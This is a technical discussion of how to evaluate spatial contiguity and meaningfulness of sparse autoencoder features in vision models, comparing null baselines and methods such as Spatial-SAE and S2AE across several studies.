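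There are reasons not to apply the tie in Moran's I directly to photographs. Benson and colleagues computed the score from the averages of neighbouring tiles, and their 1,500 tiles are spread over the world's land, so a tile's eight nearest neighbours are typically hundreds of kilometres away. The score therefore measures whether a feature is regional, not whether its active pixels form an unbroken area within one picture. When they looked inside tiles at a few woodland features, the frozen-decoder features were high on almost every pixel of their strongest tiles, while the trained features varied within the tile.

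The number of dimensions also matters. AlphaEarth vectors have 64 dimensions, and the closest of 1,024 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.41 with any given target. In the 768 dimensions of a Base-size vision transformer, the closest of 24,576 random directions would reach only about 0.15. A random dictionary is therefore a poorer substitute there, and another of Benson and colleagues' experiments supports this. With 16 active features on a 768-dimensional satellite model, the trained SAE explained 65% of the variance and the frozen one 15%. With more active features, however, their concept counts were still nearly the same (94% against 92%). My guess is that they could still tie on Moran's I too, but nobody appears to have checked.

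Better reconstruction also doesn't prove that the learned features are the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* adds that after short training runs, reconstruction can look finished while decoders from different runs are barely more similar than random dictionaries, within 1.5% of that baseline. Longer training made the decoders more similar.

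### An untrained backbone

An SAE with a frozen decoder still uses activations from a trained backbone, so it can't isolate what pretraining contributes. To find that out, researchers can train a normal SAE on the activations of a backbone with random weights. Neighbouring patches of sky have similar pixels, so even an untrained vision transformer tends to give them similar vectors. Some of the SAE's features would therefore probably be contiguous just because photographs are smooth.

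Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used this baseline on 909,873 CT and MRI images. They trained SAEs on DINOv3, the medical model BiomedParse, and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights, using 32 configurations for each. Their SAEs encode one vector per image and produce no activation maps, so the results don't measure contiguity, but they do show which scores an untrained backbone can match.

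| | Random BiomedParse | Trained BiomedParse | Trained DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.587–0.915 | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 |
| Monosemanticity | 0.038–0.202 | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 |

Reconstruction quality did not reliably distinguish trained backbones from the random one, since some SAEs on the random backbone explained more variance than any on DINOv3. Testing how well SAE features predict which anatomical structures an image contains worked better. SAEs on the random backbone scored between 0.606 and 0.651, where random guessing would score 0.5. The best SAEs on the trained backbones kept at least 90% of the original vectors' scores, which were 0.907 and 0.912.

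The random baseline's monosemanticity range overlaps with that of trained BiomedParse, although Wesp and colleagues write that the baseline falls well below both trained models. The best trained BiomedParse configurations are clearly better than the random ones, but the worst are not. DINOv3 lies entirely above the random range, but it has a different architecture, and Wesp and colleagues did not test an untrained copy of it.

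They also tested single features against a second null. For each feature, they took the ten images that activate it most and measured how similar the sets of visible organs were. They then computed the same similarity for 100 random groups of ten images. This null keeps the images and their labels but replaces the feature's top images with a random selection. The design is reasonable, but they counted a feature as above the null whenever it beat the average of the 100 groups. A feature whose top ten images were a random group would do that about half the time.

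In the two SAEs they selected, 3,682 and 3,577 of the 8,192 features passed, or about 45% and 44%, although some of the rest may never be active. These counts alone are no evidence of structure. They would have been much more informative if a feature had to beat at least 95 of the 100 random groups to pass.

A similar problem has appeared with language models. Benson and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs on untrained models scored about as well on automated interpretability as SAEs on trained ones. None of these studies measured the contiguity of SAE features on an untrained vision transformer, which would be a natural next experiment.

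### The same positions without the picture

Even when the backbone and SAE are both trained, a high score can have nothing to do with the picture, as the row features show. *Sparse Groundings* tests for this with a blank image. Researchers commonly train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict a property of an object from the patches that cover it. The benchmark starts with this procedure, then repeats it with the same patch positions in a uniform blank image, which keeps the number of patches and their coordinates but removes the content.

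In one test, the probe had to predict which cell of a 7 by 7 grid contained the object. Using the object's patches in the SigLIP 2 backbone, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.991, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. It reached 0.998 on the blank image. The probe could score this well without any information about the object because each patch encodes its own position and the patches were chosen to cover the object. The same pattern held in all eight representations in the benchmark, two of which were SAE codes.

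A second control uses the same number of background patches from the original picture, which keeps the context but removes the object. In every model, the probes could recover an object's identity and attributes as well from these patches as from the object's own. But on natural photographs with annotated boxes, the object's patches beat the strongest control in five of six models. The exception was again a Masked Autoencoder.

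*Sparse Groundings* does not score contiguity, but its blank control is easy to adapt by running the blank image through the backbone and the SAE and computing the feature's map. A feature for the second row from the top would still activate along that row, and a feature for grass should not activate. But a blank image is unlike anything the backbone saw in training, so a feature might respond to it in ways that have little to do with position.

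*Readout Blindness* (2026) tests whether models that combine images and text can tell left from right. To estimate chance, it replaces each image with another from the same benchmark and leaves the captions and answers unchanged. In one test, accuracy was 65.80% with the correct images and 49.44% with the swapped ones. The benchmark compares each method with its own score on swapped images, because some methods do better than others without the correct image.

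The equivalent test for an SAE feature compares its map from one photograph with the annotated mask from another. Suppose grass fills the bottom four rows of every photograph in a collection, and a feature is active in those rows whatever the picture shows. Its overlap with the grass is perfect. Shifting its maps at random lowers the average overlap to 25%, so the feature scores far above the shift null. Swapping photographs leaves the overlap perfect, which shows that the feature's match with grass does not depend on the picture.

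### When a strong null removes real structure

A feature that does detect grass would also score perfectly on this collection and fail the swap test, because the grass is always in the same place. The null removes the effect of position, including real regularities in where things appear in photographs. Only a collection with grass in different places could distinguish a grass feature from a position feature.

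Random directions raise a similar difficulty when the backbone groups patches by object. Even a random direction may then outline a dog, so a trained feature that follows the dog exactly could score the same as random directions on Moran's I. Equal scores would mean only that the feature's contiguity comes from the backbone, not that its map is an artefact.

This objection is sound, but it only limits what can be concluded when an SAE fails to beat a strong null. Strong nulls are still worth using, and the objection is a reason to report several together. Suppose that, at equal sparsity, the average Moran's I is 0.10 for an SAE on an untrained backbone, 0.30 for random directions in the trained backbone, 0.31 for an SAE with a frozen decoder, and 0.32 for a fully trained SAE. Most of the contiguity would then come from pretraining the backbone, and almost none from learning the dictionary.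 Reporting only the 0.32 and a p-value from shuffled patches would hide this.

### Matching the null to the claim

The shuffle null, reported with an effect size, is enough to support a claim that a map is not random scatter. A claim that one feature is unusually contiguous requires comparison with random directions from the same backbone that are active at the same number of patches as the feature.

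For a new SAE design, the suitable null is the same design with a frozen decoder. This matters most when the design itself smooths the maps. The convolution that Mencattini and colleagues added to their SAE would probably make the maps of random directions more contiguous too. Comparing the new design with an ordinary SAE would show the total effect of the change, but not whether the SAE had learned better features.

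Showing how pretraining affects contiguity requires comparing each backbone with an untrained copy, using the same patch size and images. Without that comparison, a difference between two backbones could come from their architectures.

To claim that a feature follows the content of pictures, one needs a comparison with blank or swapped images, and the objects should vary in position. These controls don't establish which content the feature follows. A feature for green things would match a mask of grass better on the original images than on swapped ones, because grass is usually green. Ruling that out requires pictures in which grass and green don't occur together, such as dry yellow grass and a green car.

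## Whether more contiguous features are more meaningful

Testing whether the more contiguous features in an SAE also tend to be more meaningful requires a measure of meaning that doesn't depend on the shape of a feature's map. Most measures in use depend on it at least a little. Tests with blank and swapped images don't answer the question, because they test whether a feature's map depends on the image.

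### Four ways to measure meaning

Normalised F1 compares features with annotated masks. Mencattini and colleagues compute it on ADE20K as follows:

1. Take the photographs that contain a class, such as "grass", and count a feature as active wherever its value is above zero.
2. For every feature, compute F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of patches where the feature is active inside the mask, FP the number where it is active outside, and FN the number of mask patches it misses.
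3. Keep the feature with the highest F1 for the class.
4. Divide its F1 by the F1 of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the same class from the backbone's vectors.
5. Average the ratios over all classes for which the probe's own F1 is above 0.6, and multiply by 100.

A score of 57.5 means that the best single feature for a class does, on average, 57.5% as well as the probe. With 150 classes and 3,072 features, the average leaves out at least 95% of the features. A feature that detects wheels well can still score low, because its nearest class may be "car" and it misses most of each car. Step 1 also hides some false alarms. If a feature is active on both grass and carpets, its activity on carpets lowers its score for grass only when a photograph contains both, so the score only partly tests whether a feature responds to one concept across images.

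The MonoSemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no annotations. It measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. Written as a weighted average over pairs of images, it is

MS = Σ aᵢaⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Here aᵢ is the feature's activation on image i, and eᵢ is a vector describing the whole image. The score doesn't use the activation map, which makes it attractive for comparisons with contiguity. But it also can't distinguish a feature for dogs from a feature for the lawns they stand on if both have the same top images. A feature for an abstract concept such as "three" would probably score low, because pictures of three dogs look very different from pictures of three balls.

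The score also depends on which model supplies the vectors. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on DINOv2 with SAEs trained on VideoMAE, a model that learned from video. When each backbone supplied its own vectors, the DINOv2 features scored 0.32 to 0.37 and the VideoMAE features about 0.97. When CLIP supplied the vectors for both, all scored 0.67 or 0.68. A difference in MonoSemanticity between two backbones may therefore reflect only how similar each backbone's vectors are across all images.

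Gohil and colleagues found in *ViSAEBench* that a high score also doesn't predict how well features support fine-grained classification. One plausible reason is that a feature active on all small brown birds has very similar top images but doesn't help tell a sparrow from a finch.

A third approach matches features to concepts that people have annotated. Chiaburu and colleagues cite work by Klotz and colleagues (2026) that does this on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Annotations can include parts and attributes as well as objects, so a feature for red wings can find a match even if the dataset has no class for red wings. This approach misses any concept the annotators left out, and a match doesn't establish that the concept is what activates the feature.

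In the fourth approach, a language model judges the features, and the result depends on what the model is shown. Mencattini and colleagues show it pictures with the activation maps drawn on them. Chiaburu and colleagues instead divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid, caption every cell, and give the model the captions and activation values from five images that strongly activate the feature. The model proposes a concept, then uses it to predict the feature's values on ten more images, five of which are random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

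In a small survey, these scores correlated fairly well (0.62) with those of people who did the same task. But the survey covered two features, and the correlation rests on 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. The captions also lose detail. Each cell contains many patches, so a hole of one or two patches would hardly affect the result.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of how meaningful features are. Chiaburu and colleagues scored 27 combinations of SAE, backbone and dataset. The combination with the highest language-model score (0.433) had the second-lowest MonoSemanticity (0.001), while the one with the highest MonoSemanticity (0.106) had a language-model score of only 0.162. Any claim that contiguous features are more meaningful therefore has to specify the measure of meaning.

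### How Spatial-SAE works

Mencattini and colleagues supply the most detailed evidence, because they built Spatial-SAE, which favours contiguous features, and measured what else changed. Spatial-SAE splits each patch's code into two parts with separate features. The smooth code is for content a patch shares with its surroundings, such as grass. The local code, which they call the innovation, is for content specific to the patch, such as a boundary or a small object.

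The encoder processes each patch in five steps:

1. It collects the vectors of the neighbouring patches, up to 12 of them, but not the vector of the patch itself.
2. It turns the average of these vectors into an attention query and the separate vectors into keys and values. The output of the attention, after the sparsity rule, is the smooth code s.
3. It decodes s and subtracts the result from the patch's own vector.
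4. It encodes the remainder to get the local code r.
5. It decodes r and adds the two decoded vectors to reconstruct the patch.

Training then adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

penalty = μ × [ Σ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² / m + (λ Σ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²) / n ]

The sums of differences run over neighbouring pairs of patches, and m and n are the numbers of smooth and local features. The first term is the Dirichlet energy of the smooth code, so it grows when neighbouring patches have different smooth codes. The second term favours local codes that change from patch to patch. The constant λ, the largest eigenvalue of the grid's Laplacian, keeps the second term from becoming negative. Without λ, ever larger local codes could lower the loss without limit. The number μ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

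In the TopK version, 14 of the 16 active features per patch belong to the smooth code and two to the local code, so the encoder selects 14 features without using the patch's own vector. If a stone lies in the middle of a lawn, its patch may well get the grass feature from its neighbours, and the two local features have to correct the error. Unlike an ordinary SAE, Spatial-SAE can add contiguity that the backbone's vectors lack, so its contiguous maps are weaker evidence about what the backbone represents at each patch.

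### Better features at a cost in reconstruction

On ADE20K, the TopK version of Spatial-SAE raised region coherence (how well the whole code follows annotated regions) from 15.5 to 25.9. Region coherence and normalised F1 both rose under all four sparsity rules that Mencattini and colleagues tried, but R², the share of variance that the SAE explains, fell each time.

| Sparsity rule | Normalised F1 | R² (%) |
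|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 → 65.4 | 70.4 → 52.4 |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 → 60.3 | 69.2 → 52.4 |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 52.1 → 56.7 | 52.2 → 41.4 |
| ReLU with a penalty on activations | 50.5 → 55.5 | 53.7 → 39.1 |

The gains carried over to COCO-Stuff, a second annotated collection. With the settings chosen on ADE20K, normalised F1 rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points and region coherence by 6.5 to 9.0. This is good evidence that one change to an SAE can improve both properties.

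The table compares SAEs with the same number of active features, but Mencattini and colleagues also varied that number, so SAEs that reconstruct equally well can be compared. The gain is smaller in that comparison. An ordinary TopK SAE with 8 active features and a Spatial-SAE with 64 both have an R² of 61.1%. Their normalised F1 scores are 58.0 and 61.0, a much smaller gap than the one in the table. At an R² of about 70%, the gap disappears, with the ordinary SAE scoring 57.5 with 16 active features and Spatial-SAE scoring 57.3 with 256.

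Mencattini and colleagues would object to matching SAEs on reconstruction. They argue that when the number of active features is fixed, a dictionary that mixes concepts can reconstruct the vectors better than one that keeps them apart, so cleaner features come with some loss of R². They have a point, since the ordinary TopK SAE never exceeded 58.0 at any sparsity level they tested, while Spatial-SAE reached 67.0. But an SAE that explains half the variance in the backbone's activity leaves the other half undescribed. Most of Spatial-SAE's extra loss is in fine spatial detail, where one would expect to find eyes and window frames. The ordinary SAE's advantage in R² grows from 0.11 for slowly varying patterns to 0.37 for rapidly varying ones.

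They also tested Spatial-SAE on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. In all 300 settings, the TopK version matched the concepts' true locations better than an ordinary SAE did. They avoided generating the data from the model behind their own penalty, but most of the artificial concepts still spread smoothly over neighbouring patches. The result therefore shows that favouring contiguity helps when concepts are contiguous. It doesn't show how often concepts in a real backbone are contiguous. In further tests with the strongest of three penalties, Spatial-SAE located the concepts less well than the ordinary SAE in 20% of the settings.

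### When coherence and F1 move apart

Spatial-SAE differs from an ordinary SAE in several ways, so we can't tell from the overall result whether features match concepts better because they are more contiguous. Mencattini and colleagues therefore varied only the penalty. They used a simpler version of the TopK model that computes the smooth code from the patch's own vector. The table gives the median changes over 14 matched pairs of models.

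| Change in μ | Region coherence | Normalised F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.001 | +2.5 | +6.5 | −5.5 |
| 0.001 → 0.01 | +0.1 | +6.8 | −25.9 |
| 0.01 → 0.1 | +16.0 | −43.1 | −27.9 |

The weakest penalty improved both region coherence and normalised F1. The strongest raised region coherence but lowered normalised F1 in all 14 comparisons. Choosing between these models by region coherence alone would have selected the ones whose features match annotated classes worst, by a wide margin.

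Region coherence can rise like this because it doesn't use the names of the regions. Suppose a code has only a few broad features left, and they divide each photograph into its main areas. Codes would be more similar within areas than between them, so region coherence would be high. But a few features can't match 150 classes, so F1 would collapse. Region coherence may also have risen because it leaves out patches whose code is entirely zero. If the strong penalty zeroed the codes of many patches, the score would describe only the rest. Counting the active features and the all-zero patches would show which explanation is right.

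A defender of spatial coherence could fairly object that the 43-point fall is not typical, because the strongest penalty broke the model. R² fell by a median of 28 points in that step, and even the configuration with the best F1 at μ = 0.01 explained only 35% of the variance before that step. Few people would use an SAE in that state, and we may learn little about working SAEs from its behaviour.

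It applies less strongly to the middle row, where F1 rose by almost seven points and region coherence hardly changed, so features matched classes better without the code following regions any better. Either score can therefore improve without a similar improvement in the other, although reconstruction also got much worse at the middle step.

A control with a single code gives further evidence at a milder setting, μ = 0.001. Mencattini and colleagues left out the local part and penalised differences between neighbours across the entire code. Compared with the two-part code, this smoothing raised region coherence by 2.9 points on average, though the difference varied a lot between configurations, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. It also made the code match concepts less well, with a lower normalised F1 in all 14 comparisons, by 6.1 points on average. R² differed by less than one point,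 so a broken model can't explain this result.

Whether more coherent features also match concepts better depends partly on how the encoder uses neighbouring patches. Replacing the patch's own vector with a convolution over its neighbours raised region coherence by a median of 2.2 points but slightly lowered F1. The attention step in the final Spatial-SAE raised coherence by 2.7 points and F1 by 2.0. Attention can give more weight to neighbours that resemble the surroundings as a whole, while the convolution applies the same weights everywhere.

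All of these comparisons use region coherence, which depends on annotated outlines. None uses Moran's I or another score that can be computed from the map alone. Such a score would probably rise with the penalty too, since the penalty acts directly on differences between neighbours.

### Regions that come from the model's attention

Liao and colleagues take a different approach to producing contiguous features in their Structured Sparse Autoencoder (S2AE). They train it on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, using one dictionary for both image patches and words. Before computing any penalty, they divide each image into 20 regions. Patches tend to share a region if they attend strongly to each other or, to a lesser degree, if they are close together.

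Two penalties then push the features towards these regions. For each feature and region, S2AE counts the region's patches at which the feature is active and takes the square root of that count. One penalty adds these roots over all regions and squares the sum, which discourages a feature from being active in many regions. For example, the squared sum is 4² = 16 if a feature is active at 16 patches in one region, but (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 64 if it is active at 4 patches in each of four regions.

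The other penalty adds the roots over all features within a region. One feature that covers a region of 16 patches contributes 4, whereas 16 features that are each active at one patch contribute a total of 16. The penalty therefore favours a few shared features per region. Neither penalty depends on whether the active patches touch, so S2AE encourages contiguity only to the extent that the regions themselves are contiguous.

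Liao and colleagues score each feature by finding the region that best fits its active patches, then dividing the number of patches in both by the number in either. At layer 15, the average score rose from 0.516 with an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.594 with S2AE. Explained variance stayed above 99%, and the number of active features per patch fell from 256 to between 180 and 215, depending on the layer. S2AE thus avoided the trade-off with reconstruction seen in Spatial-SAE.

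However, this test and the training penalty use regions from the same procedure, so a higher overlap shows that the penalty worked, not that the regions correspond to concepts. Liao and colleagues did not compare the regions with human annotations.

The S2AE ablation also shows that one kind of fragmentation can improve while the other gets worse. Individual features fitted regions better in the full S2AE than in an ordinary SAE (an overlap of 0.555 against 0.524 in this experiment), but patches within the same region shared fewer active features (a score of 0.153 against 0.199). With the first penalty alone, the sharing score dropped to 0.080.

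The MonoSemanticity scores are a more independent test, and the results are mixed. Liao and colleagues divide features into those with both a visual and a textual meaning and those with only a visual one. They highlight the first group, whose visual scores improved in every layer. In the second group, scores fell in three of the four layers. S2AE also moved many features from the first group into the second, which grew from 27% to 58% of features at layer 15. The last column of this table shows the average across both groups, weighted by each group's share of the features.

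| Layer | Visual and textual | Visual only | Both groups, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.510 → 0.546 | 0.495 → 0.517 | 0.507 → 0.538 |
| 10 | 0.501 → 0.534 | 0.487 → 0.445 | 0.498 → 0.489 |
| 15 | 0.492 → 0.518 | 0.479 → 0.441 | 0.488 → 0.473 |
| 20 | 0.490 → 0.501 | 0.470 → 0.454 | 0.484 → 0.481 |

Overall, visual monosemanticity improved only at layer 5. At layer 15, it fell even though overlap with the regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Liao and colleagues give no error bars for the falls, which are small, so the results are better evidence against a general improvement than for a general decline.

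### Smoothing over time

Video offers a related test, since a feature can flicker between frames just as it can have holes within a frame. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* measures coherence over time as the correlation between a feature's values in consecutive frames, which is much like Moran's I with the next frame as the only neighbour. The raw DINOv2 vectors scored 0.435 and an ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.277. The clips show hands doing things to objects, and the paper tested meaning by measuring how often a linear probe could identify the action from the SAE's codes.

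The simplest remedy for flicker is to average each code with earlier ones. One version added 30% of the current code to 70% of the running average. Probe accuracy dropped from 19.1% to 7.1%, and coherence rose only from 0.277 to 0.280. A version with equal weights lowered coherence to 0.210. A third method, which picked each frame's features from those active in that frame or the one before, lowered it to 0.150. These last two methods also cut accuracy to about 8%. The results show that smoothing can destroy information about actions, but they are weak evidence of a trade-off between coherence and meaning, because none of the methods raised coherence much.

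Training the SAE to give the same patch similar codes in consecutive frames worked better, raising coherence to 0.299 and accuracy to 20.2%. One version that combined this training with a Matryoshka dictionary raised coherence by more than half again, to 0.462, which is higher than that of the raw vectors. Its accuracy was no better, at 20.0%.

Here too, whether the more coherent SAE was also more meaningful depends on the measure of meaning. Training for consistency over time raised probe accuracy but lowered MonoSemanticity from 0.359 to 0.337. Another variant, which mostly compared neighbouring patches within a frame, raised coherence to 0.306 and MonoSemanticity to 0.375 but lowered accuracy to 18.3%. The differences are modest.

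### Whether raters reward smooth maps

Language-model ratings seem to avoid the limits of fixed labels, since a rater can recognise a concept that isn't on any list. Mencattini and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the rater. For each class, they took the feature with the best F1 from each SAE and made a panel of the seven images that activated it most. Each image appeared twice, once plain and once with the active patches in red and a dark outline around them. The rater described what the patches had in common and scored map quality and monosemanticity, each from 1 to 10.

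Spatial-SAE scored higher on both measures under every sparsity rule. On COCO-Stuff, map quality rose by 0.34 to 0.74 points and monosemanticity by 0.14 to 0.73. The rater did not know which SAE or class a panel came from.

The map-quality scores can't be evidence that contiguous features are more meaningful, because they partly measure contiguity itself. Under the scoring instructions, the score depends on how completely and tightly the map covers the object, and maps that are "diffuse, scattered, or on other things" get low marks. A smoother map of a large object will usually score higher, even if the feature responds to the same concept as before.

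Monosemanticity is a better test, since the rater is instructed to judge only whether the active regions show the same thing in all seven images. But it is easier to tell what a region shows when the outline encloses a whole cat than when it encloses six scattered patches of fur. Under the instructions, the rater should also lower the score when some of the images are ambiguous, so a fragmented feature could lose points for being hard to read even if it responds only to cats. Hiding the name of the SAE doesn't prevent this, because the smoothness is visible in the map.

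The choice of images may add to the effect, because ranking them by total activation favours large active regions. Liao and colleagues also consider location, ranking images by the product of a feature's mean activation and its overlap with one of the attention-based regions. They want the language model to see complete, recognisable objects, which is sensible if the aim is to name a feature. But both their summaries and their MonoSemanticity scores are then based on images in which the feature's map is relatively tidy, so the scores are less informative about images in which the same feature is scattered.

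A simple control would measure how much smoothness alone raises the ratings. Researchers could take the panels from an ordinary SAE, fill the holes in the maps and remove the isolated specks, and have the same model rate them again. The features and images would be the same, so any rise in the monosemanticity score would come from the smoother maps. They could also show only a small crop around each feature's strongest patch, which would hide the shape of the map from the rater. If Spatial-SAE still scored higher on the crops, that would be much stronger evidence that its features are more consistent.

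### The comparison between individual features

Someone looking at a heat map wants to know whether, within one SAE, a feature with contiguous maps is more likely to be meaningful than a feature with scattered ones. The comparisons so far don't answer this, because they are all between whole SAEs. An SAE's average contiguity and average meaningfulness could both improve without any such relationship, for instance if training made some features more contiguous and others more meaningful.

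The direct test would be to compute a contiguity score and a meaning score for every feature and correlate them. The contiguity score should not use labels, because otherwise the same annotations would influence both scores. Mencattini and colleagues compute a graph frequency for each feature and an F1 for each pair of feature and class, which is most of what the test requires. But neither they nor the other studies in this section appear to report the correlation. Chiaburu and colleagues use the closest method, but they correlate averages over 27 SAE configurations, and none of their metrics is spatial.

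A positive correlation would not by itself show that more contiguous features are more meaningful. Moran's I tends to be higher for features that represent large things, such as sky and walls, which are probably also easier to match than small things such as spoons. The two scores could therefore rise together only because both depend on object size, unless the comparison is limited to features with the same class and similar numbers of active patches.

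Normalised F1 would be a poor choice of meaning score for this test. A feature can reach a perfect F1 only by reproducing the mask, and most masks are contiguous, so the best-scoring features would have to be contiguous too. It would be safer to test how well each feature's highest activation anywhere in an image predicts whether the image contains the class. This ignores where the active patches are, so the shape of the map can't affect the result. Using a test set with grass in some photographs and other green things in the rest would also make it possible to count the false alarms that normalised F1 leaves out.

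Even a well-controlled correlation could be misleading if it covered the whole dictionary. Positional features would lower the correlation, and features for lawns and skies would raise it. These effects could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero even though contiguity might be a useful guide without the positional features.
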